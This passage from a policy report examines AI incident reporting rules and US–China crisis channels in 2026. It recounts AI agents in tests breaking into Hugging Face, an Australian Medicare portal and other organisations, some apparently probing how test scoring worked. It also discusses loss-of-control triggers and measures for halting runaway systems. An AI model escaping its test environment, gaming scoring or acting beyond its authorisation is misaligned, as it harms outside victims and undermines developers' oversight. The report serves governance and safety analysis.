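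- hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries
- users of xAI's Grok made sexualised fake images of real people, some of them minors, at up to about 6,700 an hour
- chatbot users in many countries suffered psychological harm
- Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news
- a Russian propaganda network planted material online for AI models to learn from

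Two incidents led to an alert. In one, security researchers found about 1.5 million access tokens in the exposed database of a platform for AI agents. In the other, an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The assessors discarded an alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed AI involvement, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting. In the shooting case, the user's use of AI had been a chance to detect the danger, but AI had not caused it.

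The exercise also revealed four reasons why reporting rules miss incidents:

- Some rules wait for confirmed harm. By the time anyone can prove that a stolen model has hurt people, it may be too late to contain it.
- Most rules judge each event separately. One fake image might rate level 2 or 3, while the whole flood of them reached level 4 or 5.
- Legal terms can be impossible to test in a hurry. A developer can't quickly decide whether an event infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".
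- The rules expect an event with a beginning and an end, but some harm is continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show signs of risk such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts.

For continuous harm, Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting unusual changes. If regulators set a limit of 0.1%, for example, OpenAI would have to report once the number passed about 700,000. This could work among regulators who already cooperate, but reports of this kind of psychological harm should not go through an emergency channel between rivals, where they would compete for attention with reports of runaway agents.

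Even a perfect duty on developers to report incidents would miss some. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that state influence campaigns had left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them. In many other incidents, only the developer sees the danger, while the harm is visible only to outsiders.

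The test is weak evidence that the framework would work in an emergency. Its designers chose the ten incidents and judged them themselves, at their desks and with hindsight. They could not check their answers against those of independent assessors or an agreed list of right answers. The two Russian cases also overlap, since the same database entry appears under both.

The results show that the rules leave much to judgement. Gomez and colleagues propose excluding no field of use, yet they discarded the Israeli case because it was military. They write in one place that the severity step caught the fake images, but in another that the images never reached level 4 and were escalated only because the harm crossed borders. If the designers can read their own rules in two ways, officials from rival countries will too. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently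 and recommend exercises with a wider group.

### What developers must tell their own governments

Any trigger between countries depends on reporting duties at home. The table shows the main ones as of December 2026.

| Rules | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models, such as deaths or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" in the Act; in the code, two days for critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches and longer for other harm | In force since August 2025 |
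| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same incidents as in California | State authorities | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | State authorities | 72 hours | Takes effect at the beginning of 2027 |
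| China's cybersecurity reporting rules | Cybersecurity incidents above a set level of severity | Provincial internet regulators, or the sector's regulator and police for critical infrastructure | Four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure | In force since 1 November 2025 |

These laws mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. SB 53 covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, according to Gomez and colleagues. Its one clear trigger that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that none of the breakouts so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws. The fines for reporting late are also small, at most $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat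 violations in New York (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

The EU's definition is also uncertain. OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report it, because the attack killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The Act also requires reporting for "high-risk" systems, a category based on how people use them, but the EU has postponed the rules on those systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

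China's reporting rules set the shortest deadlines, but they cover cybersecurity in general. A Chinese AI agent that broke into a foreign network without disrupting anything in China might fall outside them. In September 2025, regulators updated separate, non-binding guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend how providers should prepare and respond.

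No US federal law clearly requires developers to report a breakout. Under SB 53, developers report to a state emergency office, but the federal government would be the one to warn Australia or China. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The force put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for this. Three federal agencies published incident practices the next day, but these are voluntary.

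Congress is considering a firmer duty in the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July. It would give companies 15 days to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes events during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover a similar attack. As introduced, another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties to report incidents. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping stricter state laws, but has not published the new text.

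### The breakouts of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI told the public the next day. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, a motive that a victim who saw only 700 coordinated attackers would have been unlikely to guess.

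On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google's Gemini also hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

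The Medicare case also took months to come to light. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, dates the agent's entry to 18 June, a day earlier than Information Age does, perhaps because of the time difference. During an internal test, the agent was looking for figures on medicine spending and gained the ability to write files on the server. The Australian government has found no evidence that it reached patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after the agent's entry, and told Australia 30 days later, on 10 September. It later apologised for waiting to finish its own investigation before sharing what it knew.

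On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its models may have targeted other government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*). On 1 October, it told Australia that an agent had entered a software application of the New South Wales parks service in June, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC. The application held public archives and data on fires. Later in October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to use a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The department processed none of the visa applications.

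These delays seem to be typical. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% named the exact model and version. The count leaves out undisclosed incidents, so the true median delay is probably longer.

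In the attacks that governments reported in October and November, by contrast, people seem to have used AI tools deliberately. The European Commission detected one on 22 October. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that Britain's welfare and pensions department had to take some services offline in late November, and that Canada discovered a breach of its export permit system on 25 November. The Canadian breach affected 125,000 documents and 4,600 people or organisations, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*. Canada has not linked it to the European attacks.

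BetaKit also describes an apparent near miss. In early October, the non-profit research lab Transluce warned Canada that an AI system seemed to have tried to break into the national archives. Like OpenAI's warning to Australia, this one came from outside government.

### Who should have told whom?

The table applies a rule to these cases. The rule takes effect when an AI system gains unauthorised access to computers that its operator does not control. A developer has 24 hours from discovery to tell its own government, which then has another 24 hours to tell any country affected. A government that discovers an attack on its own systems has 24 hours to warn others who may be at risk.

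| Case | Trigger | Who would have had to tell whom | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Event | The United States, any country whose systems or users the attack affected | 22 July | OpenAI told the public on 21 July and also reported to the EU's AI Office |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Event | The United States, the home country of any foreign victim | Two days after discovery | Anthropic told the public on 30 July |
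| Medicare portal, 18 June | Event | The United States, Australia | 13 August | OpenAI emailed an Australian agency on 10 September |
| New South Wales parks service, June | Event | The United States, Australia | Two days after discovery | OpenAI told Australia on 1 October |
| Visa applications, May and August | None between countries | Anthropic, the US government | One day after discovery, if domestic rules covered it | Anthropic told the US government itself |
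| Canada's national archives, by early October | Near miss | The home country of the AI system, Canada | Next periodic summary | Transluce warned Canada |
| Canada's export permits, November | Event, possibly serious harm | Canada, other governments at risk | 26 November | Canada told the public on 30 November |

A rule that required warnings only after deaths or the destruction of infrastructure would not have produced one in any of these cases. An exemption for tests would have prevented almost as many warnings, because the incidents at Hugging Face and Medicare, Anthropic's three breaches, the visa applications and the Gemini attacks all began in tests.

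Under the eight-step framework, the Medicare breach would lead to an alert at most, and only if the assessor thought it could easily have become severe. The agent had finished by the time OpenAI discovered the breach, so nobody needed to regain control of it. The known harm was small and occurred in one country. Step 6 counts only the countries that suffered harm, so an American agent's break-in at an Australian government site doesn't qualify as cross-border harm. This is a serious gap for rivals, because an intrusion from the other country's territory is what they are most likely to mistake for an attack. A duty to notify should therefore cover alerts as well as escalations, or count the agent's country of origin.

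The Hugging Face incident exposes a different ambiguity. Step 3 requires immediate escalation if a developer lacks a confirmed ability to stop its system. OpenAI might well have been able to stop its agents if it had known what they were doing, but it did not find out until a week after the attack. Under a literal reading of Step 3, a developer could avoid escalation by not monitoring its system. Negotiators could close this loophole by also counting it as loss of control if a developer does not notice an agent's unauthorised actions within a fixed time, such as one hour.

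The pattern step depends on which dates assessors use. The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins began 23 days apart, inside the 30-day window for a shared technical cause. But OpenAI disclosed them 51 days apart, so an assessor who used the report dates would miss the connection. By 30 July, two developers had announced similar break-ins, which should have been enough for a pattern warning to other governments. Australia could have read the same news, though, so an official notice would have helped only if it had included traces to look for.

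For rivals, a short list of event triggers is most practical for urgent notices. It would require fewer judgements than a severity scale and would have covered most of the cases above. Near misses and patterns could wait for regular exchanges, where officials have time to remove sensitive details. But any reporting deadline starts with discovery, which took 54 of the 84 days in the Medicare case. Reporting within two days of discovery would have brought the warning forward four weeks, to 13 August. If OpenAI had also had to review its agents' activity within two weeks, and the review had found the breach, Australia would have known by 4 July.

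## How should a warning travel, and why do hotlines go unanswered?

A duty to report an incident within two days achieves little if the report sits unread, as OpenAI's email about Medicare did for almost 36 hours. Governments that expect to warn each other therefore agree beforehand on an incident channel, a communication link with procedures for using it. Getting the other side to answer is harder than building the link. The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and another between their defence ministries since 2008, but American officials who tried to use them in a crisis have seldom got a reply.

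### What a channel consists of

An incident channel needs seven things:

1. Named officials. Each focal point gives the other a list of the people on duty and their deputies, and updates it when someone leaves.
2. A secure link. Messages travel encrypted, over equipment that does not depend on the networks an incident might disable. A second route serves as a backup.
3. Proof that a message is genuine. A forged warning could lead a country to disconnect a healthy power grid. With a digital signature, the sender's computer uses a secret key to produce a code from the message, and the recipient checks the code with a matching public key that officials exchanged earlier in person. If anyone has altered a single character, the check fails.
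4. A standard first message. The sender fills in fixed fields instead of composing a diplomatic note.
5. Translation. The two sides agree on the meaning of technical terms in both languages before they need them.
6. A reply deadline. The sender knows when silence means that something has gone wrong.
7. A route from technical staff to leaders. Specialists judge what the message means, and written rules tell them whom to wake.

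All seven have to work at once. If each worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, a warning would get through as planned only 48% of the time.

The route to leaders is the hardest to design because it has to be fast in both directions. If five offices must approve a notice in turn, at three hours each, it leaves after 15 hours. If the duty officer is allowed to send a standard message at once and copy it to all five, it leaves within minutes, and leaders still control everything that follows. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach leaders immediately.

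The reply deadline works better if it is split into one deadline for confirming receipt and a later one for answering. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-only link on which officials can acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior officer could confirm receipt within, say, 15 minutes, so that the sender knows the warning has arrived, and the government could take a day to decide what to say.

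### An illustrative first message

The notice below is an illustration, and the incident in it is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number, time and sender | Notice 1, 14 March, 06:20 UTC, duty officer at the US focal point |
| Type | Real incident, not an exercise; urgent |
| Event | An AI agent run by an American developer entered the servers of a Chinese port operator without permission |
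| Began / discovered | 13 March, 22:00 UTC / 14 March, 04:50 UTC |
| Status | The developer has stopped the agent, but a program it installed may still be running |
| Intent | No US government body ordered the action or knew of it beforehand |
| Traces to look for | Two network addresses and the name and digital fingerprint of one file |
| Suggested action | Disconnect the scheduling server and change its passwords |
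| Not yet known | Whether the agent reached other systems, and why it left its test environment |
| Requested of the recipient | Confirmation of receipt only |
| Next update | 14 March, 12:20 UTC |
| Handling | For the port operator and the officials dealing with the incident; no publication before 16 March |

The notice leaves out the model's name and how the developer trained it, so it reveals little about capabilities. The field for unknowns lets the sender warn before the investigation is over. The recipient can't check the statement about intent, but a false one would make the sender less credible the next time. Stating that the incident is real, not an exercise, also matters because exercise data caused the American false alarm of 1979.

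China and the United States would have to write the form together. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China, favours exchanges on incident reporting but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone.

### Washington, Moscow and the sea

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following year the two governments opened a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It carried text, unlike the red telephone shown in films, so leaders had time to read carefully before they answered. Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated, so nobody had to negotiate through an interpreter in real time.

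During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going only to investigate. He sent the message before the Soviets could misread their radar. Freeman and McFarland write that the two powers used the hotline dozens of times, and they quote Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, who called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. Nobody can say how those crises would have gone without it. Washington still warns Moscow in this way. In 2023 it told the Kremlin of President Joe Biden's secret trip to Kyiv hours before he left, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

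The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. Warships and aircraft of the two navies followed each other closely, and some collided. The agreement required them to keep clear of each other's formations and give several days' public notice of dangerous exercises, and it banned mock attacks. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. These meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of a South Korean airliner in 1983. The participants were naval officers who attracted little publicity and shared an interest in not losing ships. The agreement did not end deliberate confrontation, and in 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

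The United States and China signed their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It copied the annual meetings of the US–Soviet agreement but contained no detailed rules on how ships and aircraft should behave. The two countries added such rules only in 2014, in a non-binding memorandum. The consultations have also been easier to interrupt than the US–Soviet ones. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024.

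The military hotline, called the Defense Telephone Link, took years of talks. Patterson, in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, reports that the Pentagon announced the agreement on 29 February 2008. Ordinary calls need 48 hours' notice, though critics often say that all calls do. The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), which sets out rules agreed by the United States and China, allows a request without notice in a crisis. The recipient should answer in writing within 24 hours, and the call should preferably take place within 48 hours of the request. If the official requested is unavailable, either side may suggest someone else.

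This is still too slow for many AI incidents. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, so a call arranged at that pace might have begun as the attack was ending. The form for requesting a call also has little room for a warning, since only one of its seven fields, the reason for the call, concerns the crisis. The others cover details such as the proposed time and the type of line. The mechanism is also voluntary, so a government can decline a call without breaking a commitment.

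### The calls that failed

In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. President Bill Clinton wanted to tell China's president, Jiang Zemin, that it was a mistake, and to get help for the American ambassador in Beijing, whom an angry crowd had trapped in his embassy. The Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999) reports that Clinton's aides suggested a call, but their suggestions did not lead to one. Jiang did talk to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, on the hotline between Moscow and Beijing.

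On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane, which had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan with its crew. Freeman and McFarland say that the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. Pacific Forum (2022), an American research institute, says that China answered no calls for 24 hours. The two accounts may refer to different calls. Either way, the delay came while both governments were deciding how to respond to the Chinese pilot's death and the American crew's capture.

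The military hotline did no better after it opened. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, recalls in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) that the phone "just rang". Officials of the two militaries spoke about 24 hours later, she says. When a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in 2016, the two sides seem not to have used the hotline.

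During Pelosi's visit in August 2022, neither the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, nor the country's top general, Mark Milley, could reach his Chinese counterpart. China then cancelled a series of military talks. Accounts differ on whether it also suspended the hotline. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says it did, and that the two countries agreed in November 2023 to reopen it. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* says there was no formal suspension and China simply left the line unused. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Austin asked for a call within hours, but China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refused, and his ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

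The equipment worked. China has received holiday greetings over the hotlines, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, and in 1998 Clinton used the presidential one to ask Jiang to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. David Sedney, who negotiated the military hotline for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls, but that when the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and nothing happened.

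One crisis call did succeed. In the autumn of 2020, Chinese leaders feared that President Donald Trump might start a military confrontation before the US election. Milley used the hotline to reassure his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial meetings between experts, through which the Pentagon had learned of these fears.

### Why China did not answer

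Many American analysts blame slow authorisation. The American Foreign Policy Council, a think tank in Washington, argues that nobody in the Chinese military will answer without approval from the Communist Party. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior official who talks to a foreign government on his own initiative risks accusations of foreign influence. Slow authorisation accounts well for the delays of 2001 and 2009 and for the staff who promised to call back, but not for Wei's outright refusal in 2023.

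Political signalling explains that refusal better. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defence, accused China of opening and closing channels to show pleasure or displeasure. The cancelled meetings of 2022 fit his account, as does Jiang's willingness to speak to Yeltsin but not Clinton. But signalling explains the first hours after the 2001 collision less well, since Chinese leaders may not yet have agreed on what to signal.

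Chinese leaders may also fear that answering would legitimise what the other side was doing. American ships and aircraft operate close to China, and Beijing wants them to leave. A reliable hotline makes such operations safer and therefore easier to continue, which is why Freeman and McFarland compare it to "seatbelts for speeders". In 2020 China took a call that offered reassurance about an attack it feared. In 2023, by contrast, the Americans wanted to calm a dispute over something they had just done. It is hard to tell this motive from signalling, because either would lead China to refuse calls in most of the same crises.

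Freeman and McFarland also cite Chinese writings that treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain bargaining power, which a quick call might waste. Hu Bo of Peking University gives another reason, that the weaker military power can't safely be as open as the stronger one. He contrasts this with the United States and the Soviet Union, which were roughly equal.

Most of this evidence comes from Americans, who were the callers in every case above, so it shows little about whether China would send a warning of its own. The calls were also requests for a conversation. A written notice is easier for the recipient to handle, since an official can read it and pass it on without committing the government to anything. Such a notice could have reached Beijing within minutes in 1999, although it would not have convinced the Chinese that the bombing was an accident.

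An AI incident could easily raise the same suspicions as the EP-3 collision did. If an American AI agent enters a Chinese ministry's network and Washington says that nobody intended it, the explanation will come from the same country as the intrusion, so Beijing may read the message and still refuse to discuss it.

### From Woodside to Shenzhen

When Xi and Biden met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, American participants thought Xi was serious about a channel for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times. The leaders authorised talks, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit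 a capability as a trap.

The two delegations had also come for different purposes. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the talks for China, which suggests that Beijing saw them mainly as a way to steady relations. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and treated the talks as a discussion of technological risks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, conclude that each delegation should pair senior officials with technical experts. They also want export controls kept off the agenda.

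Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this in a statement, and an official Chinese summary repeated it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The statement did not create a channel or a way to check compliance.

Trump's administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both governments. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. China announced afterwards that they had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, but the White House made no formal announcement at first. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent talked on television about a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists. In July, the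 Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent discussed a channel for AI incidents with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Both governments then confirmed the agreement in writing, the White House late on 25 September and China the next day. The table separates these and other written accounts from what officials only said aloud.

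| Meeting | US account in writing | Chinese account in writing | What officials said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | "Candid and constructive" talks; concern about misuse of AI, including by China | "In-depth, professional, and constructive" talks; objections to US restrictions on AI | American participants later described the Chinese side as dismissive of runaway AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" |
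| Beijing, May 2026 | No formal announcement of a dialogue by 19 May | An agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI | Trump said that guardrails were hard to agree on between competitors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents" | Trump said that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence" |
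| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on human control of military AI | A pledge of greater cooperation on AI | Trump announced "joint guardrails"; Bessent described an agreement on human control of major military decisions |

The September texts, which ChinaTechNews quotes side by side, match in substance but differ on what to call the technology. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference is harmless in a press release, but in an emergency both sides would need to know that "SI incident" and "AI incident" cover the same events. Neither text names the officials who would run the channel or sets a deadline for replies, and Berkowitz says it was unclear what either side would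 have to tell the other.

Separately, the governments are working on military communications. At the September summit they promised to speed up that work, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 2–3 November their defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication and prevention. Freeman and McFarland record that the two countries had set up an earlier working group on crisis communications in 2020, but the calls of 2022 and 2023 still went unanswered.

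On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting includes a pledge of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

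The larger claims came from American officials after they returned. On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent described the understanding on military AI the same day. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported a broader remark by Xi that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's remark is compatible with Bessent's account but includes no specific promise about weapons.

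The AI talks have already survived one quarrel. Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the leaders still met and discussed AI. But China had a reason to stay friendly, since it wanted to prevent further restrictions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as unfinished business for that meeting, so the leaders will have to divide their attention between trade and the AI channel.

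### A standing dialogue or a simple channel

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, have made two detailed proposals. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent forum modelled on the maritime consultations. It would have four functions:

- agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
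- exchange information regularly on risks, incidents and domestic rules
- establish procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- consult after an incident and review what happened

Representatives appointed by each government would lead a coordinating group. Its subgroups would include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists from both the military and the civilian side. The two countries would set up the forum in phases. They would adapt existing defence channels, including the military hotline, for military AI in the physical world, such as a stray drone.

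The maritime model is most useful after an incident. In September 2001, the two militaries held a special meeting under the 1998 agreement to discuss the EP-3 collision. Five months earlier, the calls had gone unanswered even though the agreement was already in force. The cancellation of 2022 shows that a government can also cancel regular meetings in protest. A large forum with many subgroups would give an angry government more meetings to cancel, but its definitions and procedures would remain usable if officials had written them down before the quarrel began.

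Elmgren and Koh propose something smaller, a channel that would carry only notices and technical information about incidents. It would be bilateral, voluntary and run by civilian agencies, and officials would use it regularly between emergencies. It would cover dangers that both governments fear, such as accidents, loss of control and theft of a model by criminals. Other mechanisms would deal with attacks that one state has clearly made on the other. The channel would have three tiers with different procedures, and the two countries could later widen its scope or admit other countries.

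Several of these features address known weaknesses of the hotlines. Technical staff at both ends could understand a notice without waiting for a general to find an expert. Excluding hostile acts by states would avoid most of the subjects China has refused to discuss. Elmgren and Koh also think China is less likely to demand concessions for taking part if both governments see a similar danger.

Regular use does not guarantee that a hotline will work when it is needed. Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings for years, and the hotline still failed when it mattered. Exchanging reports of real but minor incidents would be better practice, because officials would have to get approval to share information that was at least slightly embarrassing. Civilian control may not help much either, since the calls of 1999 and 2001 were between presidents' offices and diplomats. Kimmel,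 in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, points out that after Pelosi's visit China suspended talks on climate change as well as military ones. Elmgren and Koh concede that political shocks can disrupt any US–China channel.

Because the channel excludes hostile acts, Beijing could declare an intrusion out of scope if it suspected an attack, just when a message from Washington would be most useful. Elmgren and Koh also say that the channel is not a venue for attribution, but telling Beijing that an American agent caused the intrusion is itself attribution. A workable rule would be that the sender's admission always brings an incident within scope, whatever the recipient suspects.

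Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety, to rate 12 possible topics for talks. The former officials thought meaningful progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about almost everything. The poll had only 13 respondents, most of them Kimmel's own contacts, so it shows mainly that people who have negotiated with Beijing expect little progress.

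The smaller channel could start sooner, and an unanswered call would do less harm there because most notices need only an acknowledgement. The breakouts that developers disclosed in 2026 involved American models, so at first most warnings would go from the United States to China. China would have good reason to read them, even during a quarrel. But if an American agent were still running on rented servers in China, the United States would need Chinese officials to act, not just confirm receipt.

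## What can states do together once an incident is under way?

In the invented notice above, an American AI agent entered a Chinese port operator's servers and left behind a program that might still be running. Each government needs the other's help, because American officials may not openly shut down a computer in China without China's permission, and Chinese officials cannot order the American developer to hand over its logs.

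### Seven joint actions

International law generally forbids a state from enforcing its laws on another state's territory without that state's consent. Governments disagree about how far this restricts secret operations over the internet, but two rivals that have agreed to cooperate would have to ask for each other's consent. The table lists what they could do about an AI incident.

| Action | What it requires | Who has the power to act | Must the other state consent? |
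|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing affected systems | Network addresses and file fingerprints, and logs from developers, cloud companies and victims | Companies search their own systems; police or regulators can often demand records at home | No for searches at home; yes for searches of computers on its territory |
| Cutting off accounts and computing power | The name of the account or server, and staff who can close it at any hour | The developer or cloud company under its contract; the government where the servers stand | No if the company closes the account itself; yes if foreign officials want to disable a server |
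| Sharing patches | A tested repair and a secure way to deliver it | The software's maker publishes it and owners install it | No for publication; yes for installing it on the other state's systems |
| Helping victims | Experts, spare equipment and a request that says what is missing | The victim or its government | Yes |
| Preserving evidence | Copies made before anyone shuts the systems down, and an order not to delete logs | The government where the records are | Yes for records on its territory |
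| Joint investigation | Agreed questions, rules on access and a decision about who publishes what | Each government at home | Yes, on both sides |
| Temporary halt of similar projects | A definition of "similar", an end date and a way to check | Developers voluntarily; governments only where domestic law allows it | No for a state's own projects; yes for the other's |

Companies can often act faster than governments, because their contracts let them close a foreign customer's account without going through a foreign ministry. But they must first know which account to close. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest that cloud companies, online financial services and job platforms could check customers' identities more strictly, to make it harder for a runaway system to rent servers or earn money. They think a system that runs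 only in data centres would be fairly simple to shut down, but that tracing many copies on home computers could be impossible. The last resorts they list for further research include cutting off parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Both would do great harm, and if one state did either in another's territory, it would look like an attack.

Some countries already have a procedure for preserving evidence across borders. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, one member can ask another to have computer data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request for the data. The United States belongs to the convention but China does not, so the two would need a separate arrangement.

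### The first 72 hours of an invented incident

The table continues the port incident from the moment the American notice arrives. It assumes that the Chinese focal point reads the notice at once and that both governments want to end the incident.

| Hour | United States | China | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
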